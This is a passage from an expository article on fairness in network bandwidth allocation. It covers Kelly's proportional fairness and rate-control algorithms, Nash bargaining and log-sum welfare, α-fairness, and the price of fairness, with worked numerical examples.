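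| Fixed and equal | 2.5, 2.5 | 6.32, 3.16 | 9.49 | 20 |

The network uses the same logarithmic rule in both rows. When the users set the weights, the rule gives the sum-utility optimum, and the user who gets more out of each unit receives four times the other's rate. When the weights are equal, the rule gives the log-sum optimum of the rates. In this example that is also the log-sum optimum of the utilities, because log(4√x_1) + log(2√x_2) is half the log-sum of the rates plus a constant.

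The two cases coincide if every user's utility is log x_r, because a user with that utility chooses to pay exactly 1 whatever the price.

Whether proportional fairness maximises log-sum welfare or total utility thus depends on who sets the weights. For the same reason, a network that follows Kelly's rule with payments has no built-in protection for users who value their rate little. The sum in the theorem also measures utility in money, since each user weighs U_r against a payment. Somebody with little money will pay little for a connection they badly need, so their need counts for little in the equilibrium.

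Johari and Kelly later corrected Kelly's 1997 statement of the theorem. A loose statement can fail, for example, when a user pays nothing. Suppose a user is alone on an idle link and sees a price so high that they decide not to pay. Their weight is zero, so any rate for them, including zero, maximises the network's objective. Everybody's choices can then be consistent while the link is empty and total utility is below its maximum. The theorem has to rule this out by requiring the price a user sees to equal the true sum of shadow prices, which is zero for an idle link. Kelly's later papers avoid the problem by assuming that marginal utility grows without limit as a user's rate approaches zero, so everybody pays something.

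The theorem also assumes that users ignore their own effect on the price. Kelly thinks this is reasonable when there are many users, but a user who foresees the effect would behave differently.

### An algorithm that finds the rates

The account so far has treated the network as solving one big optimisation problem, but no computer in a real network has the information to do that. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analysed two classes of algorithm in which senders and links reach the solution by reacting to local signals. In the version closest to the Internet, each sender adjusts its own rate.

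Each link watches its total load y and marks a proportion p_j(y) of the packets that pass through. The proportion rises with the load. The receiver reports the marks back to the sender. A sender at rate x_r whose route has marking proportions μ_j gets marks at a rate of about x_r times the sum of the μ_j. It raises its rate steadily, by an amount proportional to its weight w_r, and lowers it a little for every mark:

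rate of change of x_r = κ_r (w_r − x_r × sum of μ_j on the route),

where κ_r sets how fast the sender reacts. The rate stops changing when x_r = w_r / (sum of μ_j), which is the formula for the proportionally fair rates with marking proportions in the role of shadow prices. The sender doesn't need to know how many other users there are, how many links its route has or how large they are.

For example, suppose two senders, each with weight 1, share a link that marks a proportion y/8 of its packets when the load is y. They start at rates 3 and 1, so the load is 4 and the link marks half the packets. The first sender gets 1.5 marks per second, which is more than its weight, so it slows down. The second gets 0.5, which is less than its weight, so it speeds up. These changes cancel, so the load stays at 4 while the rates converge to (2, 2), where each sender gets one mark per second.

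To prove that this always works, Kelly and colleagues found a quantity that rises until the rates settle. In Kelly's later account of the proof it is

V = (sum of w_r log x_r) − (sum over links of C_j(load on link j)),

where the cost C_j is the function whose slope is p_j. If x_r goes up slightly, V changes at the rate w_r/x_r − (sum of μ_j), which is the bracket in the algorithm divided by x_r. Multiplying by how fast x_r is changing, and adding over users, gives

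rate of change of V = sum over users of (κ_r/x_r) × (w_r − x_r × sum of μ_j)².

Every term is a square times a positive number, so V always rises except at the point where all the brackets are zero. V is strictly concave, so there is only one such point, and it is the maximum. In the example, V rises from 0.10 at (3, 1) to 0.39 at (2, 2).

V replaces the original problem's hard capacity limit with a penalty that increases gradually with load. The algorithm still settles at rates that are exactly weighted proportionally fair, but for a network whose capacities equal the link loads at those rates. If p_j is close to zero until link j is nearly full and then rises steeply, those loads are close to the real capacities.

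In the second class of algorithm, links adjust prices instead. A link raises its price when its load is too high for the current price and lowers it when the load is too low, and each sender sets x_r = w_r / (sum of prices). If both classes use the same relation between load and price, they settle at the same rates. If users also continually adjust their weights, paying w_r = x_r U_r′(x_r), either algorithm converges to the rates that maximise total utility minus the links' costs.

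The convergence proof assumes that marks arrive instantly and that rates change smoothly. Real signals take time, and *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (Kelly, 2003) explains that rates can become unstable if a sender reacts too strongly to old information. Nazerzadeh noted in 2006 that real senders change their rates in discrete steps, and that only partial results existed for this case.

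TCP, the protocol that controls most Internet traffic, is similar but doesn't reach proportional fairness. As in the 1998 algorithm, a TCP sender gets congestion signals in proportion to its rate, but it halves its rate at each one, so a faster sender both gets more signals and slows down more at each. In Kelly's model of TCP, the rate settles at a value inversely proportional to the round-trip time (the time for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return) and to the square root of the fraction of packets lost.

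TCP's dependence on round-trip time can favour the wrong routes. In Kelly's example, a user can fetch the same content from two places, one behind two short, congested links and the other behind one short, congested link and one long, empty link. If the round trip over the long link takes more than about 2.5 times as long as over a short one, TCP delivers faster from the nearer place, although this uses twice as much scarce capacity. A proportionally fair network with equal prices on the congested links would give the user twice the rate from the farther place.

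### Fair rates and fair utilities

Kelly's proportional fairness concerns rates, and a fair division of rates can be a very unfair division of utilities. Harks and Poschwatta illustrate this with a file transfer and a video call that share one link. The file transfer gains from any extra rate, but the video call needs a minimum rate to show anything. An equal split can fall below that minimum, which leaves the video user with zero utility.

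As an invented example, suppose the link has capacity 10. The file user's utility is their rate, x_1. The video user's utility is x_2 − 6 if their rate, x_2, is above 6, and zero otherwise.

| Objective | Rates | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Sum of log rates (proportional fairness) | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Sum of log utilities | 2, 8 | 2, 2 |

The proportionally fair rates leave one user with nothing of value and waste half the link. Maximizing the log-sum welfare of the utilities avoids this, but the operator has to know the video user's minimum rate to do it, and Kelly's rule was attractive partly because it required no such knowledge. Kelly's payments can't supply this information either, because the video user's utility is not concave. Harks and Poschwatta cite work by Lee, Mazumdar and Shroff showing that the usual algorithms can fail to converge and can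 congest the network when applied to utilities like this.

Maximizing the sum of log rates gives the same allocation as maximizing log-sum welfare, the sum of log utilities, if every user's utility is a constant times x_r^a with the same exponent a. The logarithm of each utility is then a constant plus a · log x_r, so the two sums have the same optimum. If the exponents differ, maximizing log-sum welfare gives weighted proportional fairness of the rates, with the exponents as weights.

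Harks and Poschwatta propose their own criterion, utility proportional fairness, which in spite of its name differs from maximising the sum of log utilities. In their scheme each sender adds up the prices q along its route and adjusts its rate until its utility equals f(q), where f is a decreasing function that all users share. With f(q) = 1/q and utility equal to rate, this is ordinary proportional fairness. In general, an allocation x meets the criterion if

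sum of f⁻¹(U_r(x_r)) × (y_r − x_r) ≤ 0 for every feasible y,

where f⁻¹(u) is the price at which a user would have utility u. With f(q) = 1/q, each change in rate counts 1/U_r(x_r) times. For the sum of log utilities it would count U_r′(x_r)/U_r(x_r) times, so that what a change is worth to the user matters as well as how well off they already are.

The difference shows on a single link of capacity 1 shared by two users with utilities x_1/9 and x_2. Users of the same link face the same price, so the criterion of Harks and Poschwatta gives them equal utilities. The first user therefore gets nine times the rate of the second.

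| Objective | Rates | Utilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Utility proportional fairness | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of log utilities | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06, 0.5 | 0.56 |

If 9 is replaced by a larger number n, total utility under utility proportional fairness is 2/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows. Harks and Poschwatta use this to prove that the loss from their criterion has no general limit. The log-sum optimum stays at equal rates and gives at least half the maximum total utility. But with n = 9 it leaves the first user with a ninth of the second's utility, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants equal utilities. Neither criterion removes the disadvantage of long routes. Under utility proportional fairness, a user whose route is part of another's gets at least as much utility as the other, unless the user with the shorter route has already reached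 the most they can use.

Most of the engineering literature works with rates, which are easy to observe. In a memo on Internet traffic, the Network Working Group argues that roughly equal rates between flows are an appropriate goal for simple best-effort traffic, for which the network promises no particular quality, without claiming that this is the only reasonable goal. One difficulty is that a flow is a connection, not a person. A user who opens nine connections on a link where somebody else has one gets 90% of it under proportional fairness between flows. In the line network with two links, a long-distance user who opens two connections instead of one raises their total rate from 1/3 to 1/2, so users can in effect choose their own weights without paying.

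Another objection to judging fairness by rates, made by Zapletal and Kuipers in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, is that Internet users typically care about how long a transfer takes. If two files of sizes 1 and 10 start together on a link of capacity 1 and get equal rates, the small one finishes at time 2 and the large one at time 11. Alone on the link, they would have taken 1 and 10, so equal rates double the small file's transfer time and lengthen the large file's by only a tenth.

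## Why a logarithm rather than another function?

The main argument for the logarithm is that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on the unit used for each user's utility. Utility has no natural unit, and nobody can easily check whether one unit means as much to one user as to another. Log-sum welfare ranks outcomes by the product of utilities, so rescaling one user's utility leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can change a ranking by the sum. The argument requires a zero point for every user, and it does not apply when users share a unit such as money. Log-sum welfare also gives identical users equal shares, but so do many other scores that penalise inequality.

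### Nash's bargaining theorem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled bargainers would agree on if both could gain from cooperating and each knew what the other wanted. He used the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern had introduced a few years earlier. In their theory, a person's choices between lotteries determine that person's utilities except for the unit and the zero, which are arbitrary, as they are when we measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If u describes somebody's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Nash set each person's zero at the outcome where the two fail to cooperate, so only the units remain arbitrary.

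The bargainers can also agree to toss a weighted coin between two outcomes. Any point on the line between two available pairs of utilities is therefore available, so the utility set is convex.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, give a modern statement of the four axioms for the solution:

- Pareto optimality: no other available outcome is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
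- Symmetry: if the utility set looks the same after the two people swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Invariance: converting one person's utilities to a different unit or zero converts the solution in the same way and has no other effect.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable and the solution is not one of them, the solution stays the same.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over no cooperation. To prove this, we choose units in which both gains at that outcome equal 1. No available outcome then has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the points between it and (1, 1) available, and those close enough to (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. So the available set fits inside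 a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line u_1 + u_2 = 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is still available after the unavailable points are removed, the fourth axiom makes it the solution for the original set too.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap goods, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. As part of the deal, Bill hands over a ball that is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 against 17) but a smaller product (56 against 60). The ball seems to go to the person who values it less only because of how Jack's numbers are scaled. Nash's theory allows anybody to multiply them all by three, and then the ball is worth 3 to Jack and handing it over gives the larger sum. Handing it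 over gives the larger product on either scale.

Nash's theorem supports maximizing the product of utilities only when the set of possible utilities is convex, so it doesn't support (8, 8) in the queue game with a = 2. In Nash's bargaining model, the two players would toss a coin for sole use of the server, giving each an expected utility of 16.

Invariance to units alone also doesn't single out the product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Bertsimas and colleagues generalise as their version of max-min fairness, divides each person's utility by the most that person could get, so the units cancel, and makes these fractions equal and as large as possible. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 10 and utility equals rate, so that both rules give (5, 5). If user 2's equipment can handle at most 5, the product rule still gives (5, 5), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about (6.7,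 3.3). This violates the fourth axiom, because user 2 loses rate when options they were not using are removed.

The product rule has a comparable flaw. If the available outcomes are all mixtures of (0, 0), (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), the product rule chooses (75, 75). If (100, 70) replaces (75, 75), the rule chooses (100, 70), and user 2 gets less, even though user 2 could now get at least as much as before for any given amount that user 1 gets. Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom rules this out, and Bertsimas and colleagues note that no rule satisfies all five axioms. Choosing the product rule therefore means preferring the fourth axiom to monotonicity.

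### Rescaling one player's utilities

Nash's theorem selects one outcome from a set, but measuring the harm from selfishness means comparing an equilibrium with an optimum, which requires a ranking of outcomes. Kaneko and Nakamura derived such a ranking in 1979. Their social welfare function is the product of individual utilities, measured from a state that is worst for everybody.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, illustrate why the choice of function matters by tripling one player's utilities in a two-player game. The utilities below reproduce the ratios they report.

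| Who sends a lot | Utilities | Sum | Product | Player 1 tripled | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 9, 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Player 1 only | 4, 1 | 5 | 4 | 12, 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Player 2 only | 1, 4 | 5 | 4 | 3, 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Both | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 6, 2 | 8 | 12 |

Sending a lot is always better for each player, before and after the tripling, so the equilibrium is the last row. The sum optimum moves from the first row to the second, and the ratio of the best sum to the equilibrium sum rises from 6/4 to 13/8. The product optimum stays in the first row with a ratio of 9/4, or 3/2 in terms of Nash welfare. If player 1's utilities are multiplied by k instead of 3, the sum optimum leaves the first row when k is above 2 or below 1/2, and the ratio of sums approaches 2 as k grows or approaches 0. The price of anarchy for the sum therefore depends on k, even though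 k doesn't affect what the players do.

Suppose a ranking of outcomes treats two players alike, prefers any outcome that is better for both, and does not change when either player's utilities are multiplied by a positive number. It must then rank outcomes by the product of the players' utilities, which is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. For example, halving player 1's utilities turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (2, 1) and (1, 2). These are mirror images, so they tie, and therefore (4, 1) and (2, 2) tie too. Any two outcomes with equal products can be turned into mirror images in the same way. If the products differ, the outcome with the larger product ties with one that is better for both players than the other outcome, so it ranks higher. With more players, the same argument applies to two of them at a time. Without the requirement to treat players alike, the ranking is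 by a weighted product, u_1^c_1 × u_2^c_2 and so on.

This argument takes the zero point as given. If an analyst may shift each user's utilities as well as rescale them, the only rankings that satisfy the axioms follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains why. Without comparisons between people, the only information such utilities add to each user's order of preference is how one difference compares with another, such as whether x is further above y than y is above z. That comparison needs three outcomes, but independence of irrelevant alternatives lets a ranking of two outcomes use only those two. A stretch and a shift can turn utilities of 4 and 2 into 100 and 99, or into 100 and 1, so all that remains is which outcome each user prefers. A fixed benchmark outcome supplies the third point,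 and the ratio of two gains over the benchmark is the same in any units.

Roberts's 1980 theorems also cover other kinds of comparison. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) restates them for engineers. The table gives the results for utilities.

| What an analyst can compare between users | Scores that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but each user has a benchmark outcome | Weighted product of gains over the benchmark |
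| Gains and losses | Weighted sum |
| Only who is better off | Utility of the worst-off user, if the score must also favour the worse-off |
| Gains, losses and who is better off | Average utility, adjusted for inequality |

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to owners of solar panels whose output a grid operator sometimes has to cut. Owner i loses θ_i per unit cut, but the operator doesn't know θ_i. Compared with a complete cut, an owner who may still sell x_i gains θ_i x_i. The product of the gains is the product of the θ_i times the product of the x_i, so the unknown θ_i do not affect the ranking of allocations. Maximising the product then gives proportional fairness in the accepted output. The same holds for data rates on a network if each user's utility is proportional to their rate.

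The argument from units treats players' utilities as not comparable, and Chen and Hooker (2020) object in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that fairness needs such comparisons. Tripling the first player's utility turns the outcome (3, 3) into (9, 3), and if both descriptions are equally good, it makes no sense to say that the players are equally well off. People also often defend the logarithm because it gives priority to whoever has least, which assumes that an analyst can tell who that is. The argument from units assumes that an analyst cannot, so anyone who uses both arguments should explain how they fit together.

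The same difficulty affects a well-known objection to the product. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, questioned it because a barely perceptible change for someone very badly off could outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, doubling one person's utility from 0.001 to 0.002 offsets halving another's from 1,000 to 500. The objection is strong if the two utilities are on a common scale, but otherwise it compares changes that the theory treats as incomparable.

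### Other degrees of aversion to inequality

If users share both a unit and a zero point, the ranking only has to survive multiplying everybody's utilities by the same number. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani note that this leaves a family of scores with one parameter for aversion to inequality. In networking the family is known as α-fairness, and Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, credit it to work by Mo and Walrand in 2000 on congestion control. The score is

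sum of u_i^(1−α)/(1 − α) if α is not 1, and sum of log u_i if α = 1.

A small increase in user i's utility raises the score by u_i^(−α) per unit. At α = 0 every unit counts the same, and at α = 1 it counts 1/u_i, which is the slope of the logarithm. If two users have utilities 9 and 1, a small gain for the poorer user counts 9 times as much as the same gain for the richer one at α = 1, and 81 times as much at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, the optimum approaches max-min fairness.

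On the line network with L links, the long flow's gain from a little more rate, x_0^(−α), has to equal the loss to the L short flows, L(1 − x_0)^(−α). This gives

x_0 = 1/(1 + L^(1/α)),

which is 1/(L + 1) for the logarithm, as before. With ten links, the long flow gets anything from almost nothing to half a link, depending on α. The last column of the table shows what happens when the long flow's utility is 4x_0 instead of x_0, as if an analyst had recorded it in smaller units.

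| α | Long flow's rate, utility x_0 | Long flow's rate, utility 4x_0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Towards infinity | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Multiplying one user's utility by k multiplies that user's term in α-fair welfare by k^(1−α), except at α = 1, where it only adds the constant log k and so doesn't change which allocation maximizes welfare. If the long flow's utility is scaled up, it gets more rate when α is below 1, because it seems to make better use of capacity, and less when α is above 1, because it seems better off already.

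*Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (2018) defines a version of the problem in which the network chooses a weight for each user. The factor k^(1−α) is such a weight, so choosing units is equivalent to choosing weights when α is not 1. With weights, even α can have no effect on the allocation, since the weights that gave the long flow half a link under the logarithm do so at any α above 0.

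Apart from how it handles units, the logarithm (α = 1) is also the only function in the family for which a large enough gain to others can offset any loss that leaves a user above zero, but never a loss that leaves a user with nothing. For α below 1, a large enough gain can offset even a loss to zero, while for α above 1, no gain can offset some losses that leave the user well above zero. At α = 2, for example, if both users start at 4, cutting user 2 to 2 lowers the score no matter how much user 1 gains. Whether zero is the right place to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

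In the queue game with identical users, an α below the logarithm's value of 1 can also produce an equal split. If the throughput exponent a is above 1, any α above 1 − 1/a is enough. For a = 2, this means any α above 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 every division of the best total rate gives the same welfare. The logarithm works for every a, so an analyst can use it without knowing the exponent.

Lan and co-authors studied the α-fair family axiomatically in 2010. They split an α-fair score into a part that depends only on the total and a part that depends only on the shares, much like the split of the logarithm in the queue calculation. Their axioms lead to a family of fairness measures but don't select one member.

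Chen and Hooker complain that α has no apparent meaning outside its own formula, so it is unclear how to choose it for an application. Sundar and colleagues make the same criticism and note that in practice people try several values and then check the results with an index of equality. They propose choosing the level of equality directly, through a parameter that corresponds to the Jain index, (sum of u_i)²/(n × sum of u_i²), which is 1 when all n users have the same utility and 1/n when one user has everything. That is easier to interpret than α, but somebody still has to decide how much equality is enough. An index of this kind also can't replace the score, because, as Hall and colleagues point out, the Gini and Jain indices can rank an outcome as more equal even when it is worse for everybody, as with (2, 2) compared to (5, 4).

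### The case for the sum

The rescaling argument assumes that each user's utility can have its own unit. If both players' utilities in the game are amounts of money, tripling player 1's means tripling player 2's too. Gains and losses are then comparable between players, and Roberts's result gives a weighted sum of utilities, or an unweighted sum if users count equally. Defenders of the logarithm can reply that the same amount of money may matter much more to a poor user than to a rich one, so a common currency is not necessarily a common unit of benefit.

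Payments between users would remove most of the conflict. Nash showed that bargainers who value money alike choose the outcome with the largest total gain, then use a payment to divide that gain equally. In the tripled game, only player 1 would send a lot, and would pay 5.5 to player 2 so that each ended up with 6.5. Without payments, the log-sum optimum gives 9 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Network users often cannot make such payments.

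A deeper argument for the sum comes from choice under risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on both individual and social preferences. Both have to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society has to be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. One of the axioms is independence: if A is better than B, then replacing B with A as a prize in a lottery makes the lottery better. (This is a different condition from independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

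The log-sum of expected utilities violates the independence axiom. Take the outcomes (4, 4), (9, 1) and (1, 9), whose log-sums are 2.77, 2.20 and 2.20. A coin toss between the last two gives each user an expected utility of 5, and the log-sum of (5, 5) is 3.22. An analyst who followed this ranking would therefore choose the toss over (4, 4), then prefer (4, 4) whichever way the coin landed. Under independence, (4, 4) should rank above the toss because it ranks above both possible results.

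Averaging the log-sums of the two results instead gives 2.20, which ranks the toss below (4, 4). This satisfies independence but goes against the preferences of both users, who prefer an expected 5 to a certain 4. The sum of utilities avoids both problems, since it is 10 for the toss and for either result, and 8 for (4, 4).

The main reply is that independence may be a good rule for one person's choices but a bad one for society's. The sum rates giving user 1 the better result the same as tossing a coin for it, yet many people think the toss is fairer because user 2 gets a chance. Anyone who agrees must reject independence for social choices. For games in which players randomise, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani use the log-sum of expected utilities, so that the score is computed from the same expected utilities that guide the players. They acknowledge that using the expected value of the log-sum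 instead would be a substantively different choice.

Rescaling one player's utilities can change how a sum ranks outcomes if the weights stay fixed, but adjusting the weights can prevent this. If an analyst triples player 1's utilities and divides player 1's weight by three, Harsanyi's weighted sum ranks the outcomes as before. Choosing the weights, however, requires comparing utilities between users, which the analyst was trying to avoid, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no method for doing so.

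### Where is zero?

A weakness of the logarithm is that the log-sum optimum depends on where each user's zero is set. Suppose player 1's zero in the original game is moved down by 6 units. Player 1's utilities become 9, 10, 7 and 8 in the order of the table, and the products become 27, 10, 28 and 16. The log-sum optimum is now the third row, where only player 2 sends a lot, although the shift doesn't change the players' choices. Any downward shift of more than 5 has this effect. The sum optimum doesn't move, because adding a constant to one user's utility adds the same constant to every sum.

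Hall and colleagues expect engineers to have a natural benchmark for zero utility, such as a fallback policy, performance during a failure, or no or minimal service. The difference between no service and minimal service can be large, though. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 10. User 1 values any connection, however slow, at 100, and each unit of rate at 1. User 2 values only rate. If zero utility means no connection, user 1's utility is 100 + x_1. An extra unit of rate is then a tiny percentage gain for user 1, so the log-sum optimum gives them the slowest rate that counts as a connection and user 2 nearly all the capacity. If zero utility means a bare connection, both get 5.

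A shift in the zero point of utility can also represent different things. Suppose user 1 of a similar link, for whom utility equals rate, has a mobile connection worth 4, and the analyst counts only what user 1 gains beyond it. The log-sum optimum then maximises (x_1 − 4) × x_2 and gives user 1 a rate of 7. The same method gave the video user in the section on proportional fairness a rate of 8, because their first 6 units were useless. The video user got extra rate because of a need, but user 1 gets it because they have an alternative. Chen and Hooker make the general point that an unfair starting point in bargaining can lead to an unfair result, even if the bargaining itself is perfectly rational.

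The selfish equilibrium is another candidate for the benchmark, since it is what users get if they reach no agreement. For the queue, the product of gains over the equilibrium kept the user with the larger exponent from losing out. But the theorem behind the product requires a benchmark that is worse for everybody than any other feasible outcome, and an equilibrium rarely is. In the two-player game, measuring from (2, 2) turns (4, 1) into (2, −1), and a product with negative factors is not a meaningful score. The equilibrium becomes (0, 0), so its product is zero and the price of anarchy would divide by zero.

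Shilov, Nax and Bolognani set the zero point at receiving no resource, and assume that every other outcome is better for everybody. This seems the most defensible choice for a network where users have no other connection. For traffic, *Invariant Price of Anarchy (2025)* instead measures each user's saving from the highest cost at which they would still take part. Multiplying these savings together gives a minute more weight when the driver is close to giving up. If drivers report their own limits, some may gain by understating them.

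The price of anarchy under sum-utility welfare also depends on each player's zero point. Lowering player 1's zero by 6 leaves the sum optimum at (3, 3) but raises the best sum from 6 to 12 and the equilibrium sum from 4 to 10, so the price of anarchy falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

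## How much total utility does log-sum welfare give up?

The price of fairness is the share of total utility that an operator loses by choosing a fair allocation instead of the sum-utility optimum:

price of fairness = (largest total − total at the fair allocation) / largest total.

On a line of two links with one long flow and two short ones, if utility equals rate, log-sum welfare gives up about 17% of the maximum total utility and max-min fairness gives up 25%. Bertsimas and colleagues asked how large this loss can get for any given number of users. They assume an operator who knows everybody's utility and can impose any feasible allocation, so selfish behavior plays no part in their question.

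### The worst case for n users

Their main theorem has two assumptions. The utility set must be convex and compact (bounded, with its boundary included), and every user must have the same maximum utility, meaning the most that user could get if the operator cared about nobody else. With n users, the price of fairness is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the log-sum optimum, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

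| Users | Largest loss, log-sum | Largest loss, max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

As the number of users n grows, both limits on the loss approach 100%, but the max-min limit approaches it faster. For large n, the log-sum optimum keeps at least about 2/√n of the largest possible total utility, and max-min fairness keeps at least about 4/n.

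### Why the loss has a limit

The proof starts from the definition of proportional fairness, which the log-sum optimum satisfies when the utility set is convex. Choose units so that every user's maximum is 1, and let x be the log-sum optimum. For any feasible utilities u, the percentage changes from x add up to zero or less, and rearranging that condition gives

u_1/x_1 + u_2/x_2 + … + u_n/x_n ≤ n.

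With two users, the points where the two sides are equal form a straight line that touches the utility set at x. With more users, they form a plane, and the whole utility set lies on one side of it.

Some feasible allocation gives user i their maximum of 1. Substituting this allocation into the inequality gives 1/x_i ≤ n, so every user gets at least 1/n of their maximum at the log-sum optimum.

Now treat n as a budget, where a unit of utility for user i costs 1/x_i and nobody can have more than one unit. The total is largest if the budget goes to the cheapest users first, and these are the users who have most at x. Suppose it pays for k of them, so that no feasible total is above k. Their costs 1/x_i add up to n and average n/k, so their utilities x_i average at least k/n (the average of some positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). These k users have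 at least k²/n between them at x, and the other n − k have at least 1/n each. The log-sum optimum thus keeps at least

(k²/n + (n − k)/n)/k = k/n + 1/k − 1/n

of the largest total. This is smallest at k = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n. (Bertsimas and colleagues also cover the case in which the budget pays for the last user only in part.)

### A network that reaches the limit

Suppose two links of capacity 1 each carry one short flow, and two long flows cross both links. The log-sum optimum gives each short flow 1/2 and each long flow 1/4, for a total of 1.5. The largest total is 2, with the long flows at zero, so the loss is 25%, the maximum possible for four users. The plane from the proof follows from the link capacities. On each link, the short flow and the two long flows sum to at most 1. Adding these two inequalities and doubling the result gives 2u_1 + 2u_2 + 4u_3 + 4u_4 ≤ 4, where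 users 3 and 4 have the long flows.

The same construction works with k links, k short flows and k² − k long flows that cross every link. Maximizing log-sum welfare gives each short flow 1/k and each long flow 1/k², and the loss equals the limit for n = k² users. With ten links, there are ten short flows and 90 long ones, and the loss is 81%. Bertsimas and colleagues call such networks "by no means pathological", though every long flow must cross all ten links. The loss is much smaller if most traffic is local. For example, it is 8% with ten links, ten short flows and only one long flow.

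The 81% also depends on the benchmark, a network in which 90 of the 100 users get nothing. Bertsimas and colleagues began with the example of US air traffic controllers, who reschedule flights after disruptions. Researchers had proposed many ways to minimise the total cost of delay, which was about $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Airlines and regulators had adopted few of these proposals, ostensibly because some airlines would lose out. If nobody will accept the efficient outcome, the price of fairness overstates what an operator gives up in practice.

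### Unequal maximum utilities

The price of fairness depends on the units of utility because total utility does. In the earlier example of two users who share a link and have utilities x_1/9 and x_2, the log-sum optimum loses 44% of the largest total. If we measure the first user's utility in units a ninth as large, it becomes x_1. Every split of the link then gives the same total, so the same allocation loses none of it.

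Assuming that all users have the same maximum utility amounts to choosing a unit for each user. Bertsimas and colleagues defend this as a common way to make utilities comparable. Total utility is then the sum of each user's utility as a fraction of the most that user could get, and the percentages in the table are losses in this sum. They are also losses in throughput if utility equals rate and each user could fill the same capacity alone.

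Without equal maxima, a weaker limit follows from one step of the proof. Each user still gets at least an n-th of their own maximum, and the largest total cannot exceed the sum of the maxima, so the loss is at most 1 − 1/n in any units. For two users that is 50%, and the example gets close to it if we replace 9 with a very large number. Bertsimas and colleagues give a more detailed limit on the loss at the log-sum optimum,

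1 − [(2√n − 1)/n] × (smallest maximum / largest maximum) − 1/n + (smallest maximum / sum of all maxima).

For maxima of 1/9 and 1, this limit is 49.8%, while the actual loss is 44%. They could not establish whether any network reaches the limit when the maxima differ. Their limit for max-min fairness with unequal maxima is exact for some networks, and it applies to their generalised Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

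### Convexity and taking turns

In the queue game with μ = 6, two users and a throughput exponent of 2, fairness loses 50% of the largest total utility, well above the 8.6% limit. The equal split gives each user a utility of 8, while one user alone gets 32. With m users and an exponent a above 1, the equal split keeps m^(1−a) of the largest total. For ten users with a = 2, the loss is 90%, compared with a limit of 47% for a convex set.

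The limits don't apply because the utility set isn't convex. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which two users have three possible outcomes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (ε, ε), for a small ε > 0. The log-sum optimum is (ε, ε), which loses a fraction 1 − 2ε of the maximum total utility, and this loss approaches 100% as ε approaches 0. Dividing the utilities in the queue example by 32 turns (8, 8) into (1/4, 1/4), the case ε = 1/4.

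Link-sharing avoids the problem if every user's utility depends only on their own rate, and each extra unit of rate is worth no more than the one before. With fixed link capacities, these conditions make the utility set convex. The first condition fails in the queue, because each user's delay depends on everybody's traffic. The second fails for the video call that was useless below a minimum rate. When the call shared a link with a file transfer, the log-sum optimum lost 60% of the largest total utility, which is more than it can lose with two users on any convex set.

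Taking turns can make the missing outcomes possible, as tossing a coin for sole use of the server did in Nash's model. Suppose each of the two queue users has the server alone half the time and sends at rate 4 during their turns. If utility averages over time, each gets half of 32, or 16. This division is equal and has the largest possible total, so it maximizes both sum-utility and log-sum welfare, and the price of fairness falls from 50% to zero.

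The result depends heavily on how utility averages over time. A user who takes turns has an average throughput of 2 and a delay of 1/(6 − 4) = 0.5 during their turns. Power computed from these figures is 2²/0.5 = 8, the same as under the equal split. Taking turns therefore helps only if a user benefits more from a fast burst followed by nothing than from a steady rate with the same average. The calculation also ignores packets that arrive outside a user's turn and have to wait. A user sending a large file may not mind the wait, but a user on a phone call would.

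### Does more fairness always cost more?

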